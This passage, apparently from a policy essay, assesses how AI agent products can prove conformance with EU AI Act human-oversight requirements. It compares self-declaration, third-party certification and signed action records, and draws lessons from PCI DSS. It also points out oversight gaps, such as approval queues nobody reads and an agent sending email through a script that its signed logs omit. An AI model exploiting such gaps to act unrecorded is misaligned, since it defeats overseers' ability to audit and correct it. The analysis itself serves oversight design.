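Microsoft matches Article 14, on human oversight, to the Standard level and lists two decisions, STEP_UP and DEFER, as "wired to human approval flows". The underlying requirement only specifies the five decisions that a product may return, so a product could meet it by returning STEP_UP to a queue that nobody reads.

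Even a working approval flow may not be enough. A recruiter who has to approve 400 rejection emails a day, at 20 seconds each, will spend more than two hours on them and probably have time to read the email but not the application. Article 14 expects overseers to understand the system's limits, resist relying on it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. DIN's contents list for the oversight draft has sections on reaction time, overload and testing for automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium platform, adds that a company may later need to show what the reviewer saw when deciding. The requirement Microsoft lists for this row covers none of these points.

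Article 14 doesn't require approval before every action either. Nannini and colleagues read it as making the form of oversight depend on the risk assessment, so a later review may be enough for some actions. For irreversible actions whose remaining risk is unacceptable, people have to be able to intervene in time.

A provider that met the listed requirements would therefore still not satisfy either article, though it would have useful components. The HIPAA row has a similar gap by design, because it depends on a policy written for health data. A product could pass every test while its customer's policy exposed patient records.

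### Three ways to vouch for conformance

**Self-declaration** is the cheapest method, but Microsoft's public list of conforming products shows that a vendor can claim more than it has tested. BIAN, the banking standards body, advertises version 0.9 of its agent protocol as "EU AI Act ready" and maps it to Articles 9, 12, 13 and 14, although the harmonised standards for all four are unfinished. A self-declaration is much more credible if buyers can rerun the tests, which is practical for fixed rules. Under the AI Act, providers carry out their own conformity assessment for most listed high-risk uses, including hiring, so the law alone won't create much demand for outside certifiers.

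**Third-party certification** uses an independent examiner. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, provides a foundation by setting requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems, which are companies' procedures for handling AI. But an auditor could confirm that a company reviews its mail rules every quarter without checking that denied emails are blocked. A scheme for agent policies would need to add tests with a stub model and a stub tool, and secret test cases for judged rules.

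**Verifiable records** let an outsider check individual actions afterwards. Microsoft's conformance guide describes TRACE, a format that combines the policy version, a measurement of the hardware and a transcript of the tool calls in one signed file. An auditor can verify the file offline without trusting the company that ran the agent. Mih argues that in a dispute, a record counts as proof only if a party with no stake can check it. He also wants people to repeat such checks as records and formats change, rather than rely on a one-time certificate.

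| Method | Whom the buyer has to trust | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The vendor, unless the buyer reruns the tests | The product passed a known set of tests | Tests the vendor left out |
| Third-party certification | The certifier, usually paid by the vendor | An outsider examined a particular version | Later changes |
| Verifiable records | The signing hardware and the checking program | Which policy applied to a recorded action | Actions that no check recorded |

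If the mail assistant sends an email through a script, its signed records may all be valid and still omit that email. A full transcript can also give auditors more personal data than they need. Companies with technical staff would benefit from rerunning the tests before buying a product and checking its records afterwards. Certification is most useful to buyers who can't run the tests themselves.

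### What the payment-card industry did

Private companies have imposed a security standard before. In the early 2000s, the card networks Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB had separate security programmes for the merchants that accepted their cards. They aligned these in a single standard, PCI DSS, in 2004, and in 2006 founded a council to maintain it. The networks enforced the standard through their contracts with banks, which passed the requirements on to merchants. Merchants that ignored them risked fines or losing the ability to take cards. The largest merchants undergo a formal assessment every year, while most small ones fill in a questionnaire.

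PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026) recommends payment standards as an example for AI companies because they turn broad questions of trust into requirements that someone can test. It reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are discussing an industry body for AI testing and auditing, but developers disagree about who should evaluate models and how often. Such a body would probably start with the models, which are a different subject from a company's rules for its own agents.

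The comparison with cards also fails in more basic ways. A few networks carried most card payments and could stop a shop from taking cards, but agents act through many clouds, frameworks and private servers, and no single company can exclude an agent from all of them. The networks and banks shared the losses when a shop leaked card numbers, whereas an email misdirected by an agent mostly harms the company that sent it and its customers.

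PCI DSS specifies what a shop must protect, but it doesn't make the shop's security rules, such as those for its firewall, portable between suppliers. An equivalent for agents could therefore set minimum controls and leave every vendor's policy format in place.

Banks are the buyers most likely to ask for more. DORA has applied to EU financial firms since January 2025, and Nannini and colleagues point out that its contractual requirements pass down to those firms' technology suppliers, which may include makers of agents. A group of banks could require suppliers to accept the same Rego file, pass the same tests with a stub tool and deliver decision logs with the same fields. Such a contract would create demand for portability, which a general duty to manage risk does not. Card networks could set similar conditions for agents that make purchases, because they would control those agents' access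 to their networks as they do for shops.

### False assurance and early mandates

The card industry also shows how people can misread a certificate. The retailer Target was certified under PCI DSS in September 2013, according to its chief executive at the time. Before the end of the year, attackers stole about 40 million card numbers from it.

A badge for agent policies would be even easier to misread, because a conforming runtime can correctly enforce a bad rule. Conformance to a harmonised standard would have a similar limit. CEN's risk-management draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so a provider could follow the whole process and still accept a risk that its customers would refuse. The legal presumption of conformity adds to the danger of false assurance, though authorities can still act against a conforming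 system that presents a risk.

A badge would mislead fewer buyers if it stated what the tests covered and which tools the checks can't reach, but vendors may resist putting that much detail on a badge.

The European work also supports the worry about early mandates. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on delayed AI standards if the public enquiry goes well, and to address comments from the enquiry only in the next version. The first version that companies build to could therefore contain flaws that reviewers have already found. CEN and CENELEC describe the decision as exceptional and temporary. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned it could damage consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

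The APS draft of May 2026 illustrates this risk for agent policies. If a law had required it, vendors would have had to implement a design with no check on tool results and no settled order for masking and blocking. They could have added the missing check, but customers' lawyers might have treated the three required checks as sufficient.

Waiting for a mature format also carries a risk, because the AI Act's duties will apply to the hiring agent from December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready. Regulators and buyers could start with requirements that are unlikely to change: a denied action must not run, the log must contain the decision, and a person must be able to stop the agent. Tests for these requirements already exist or would be simple to write, and vendors could meet the requirements while the formats are still changing.
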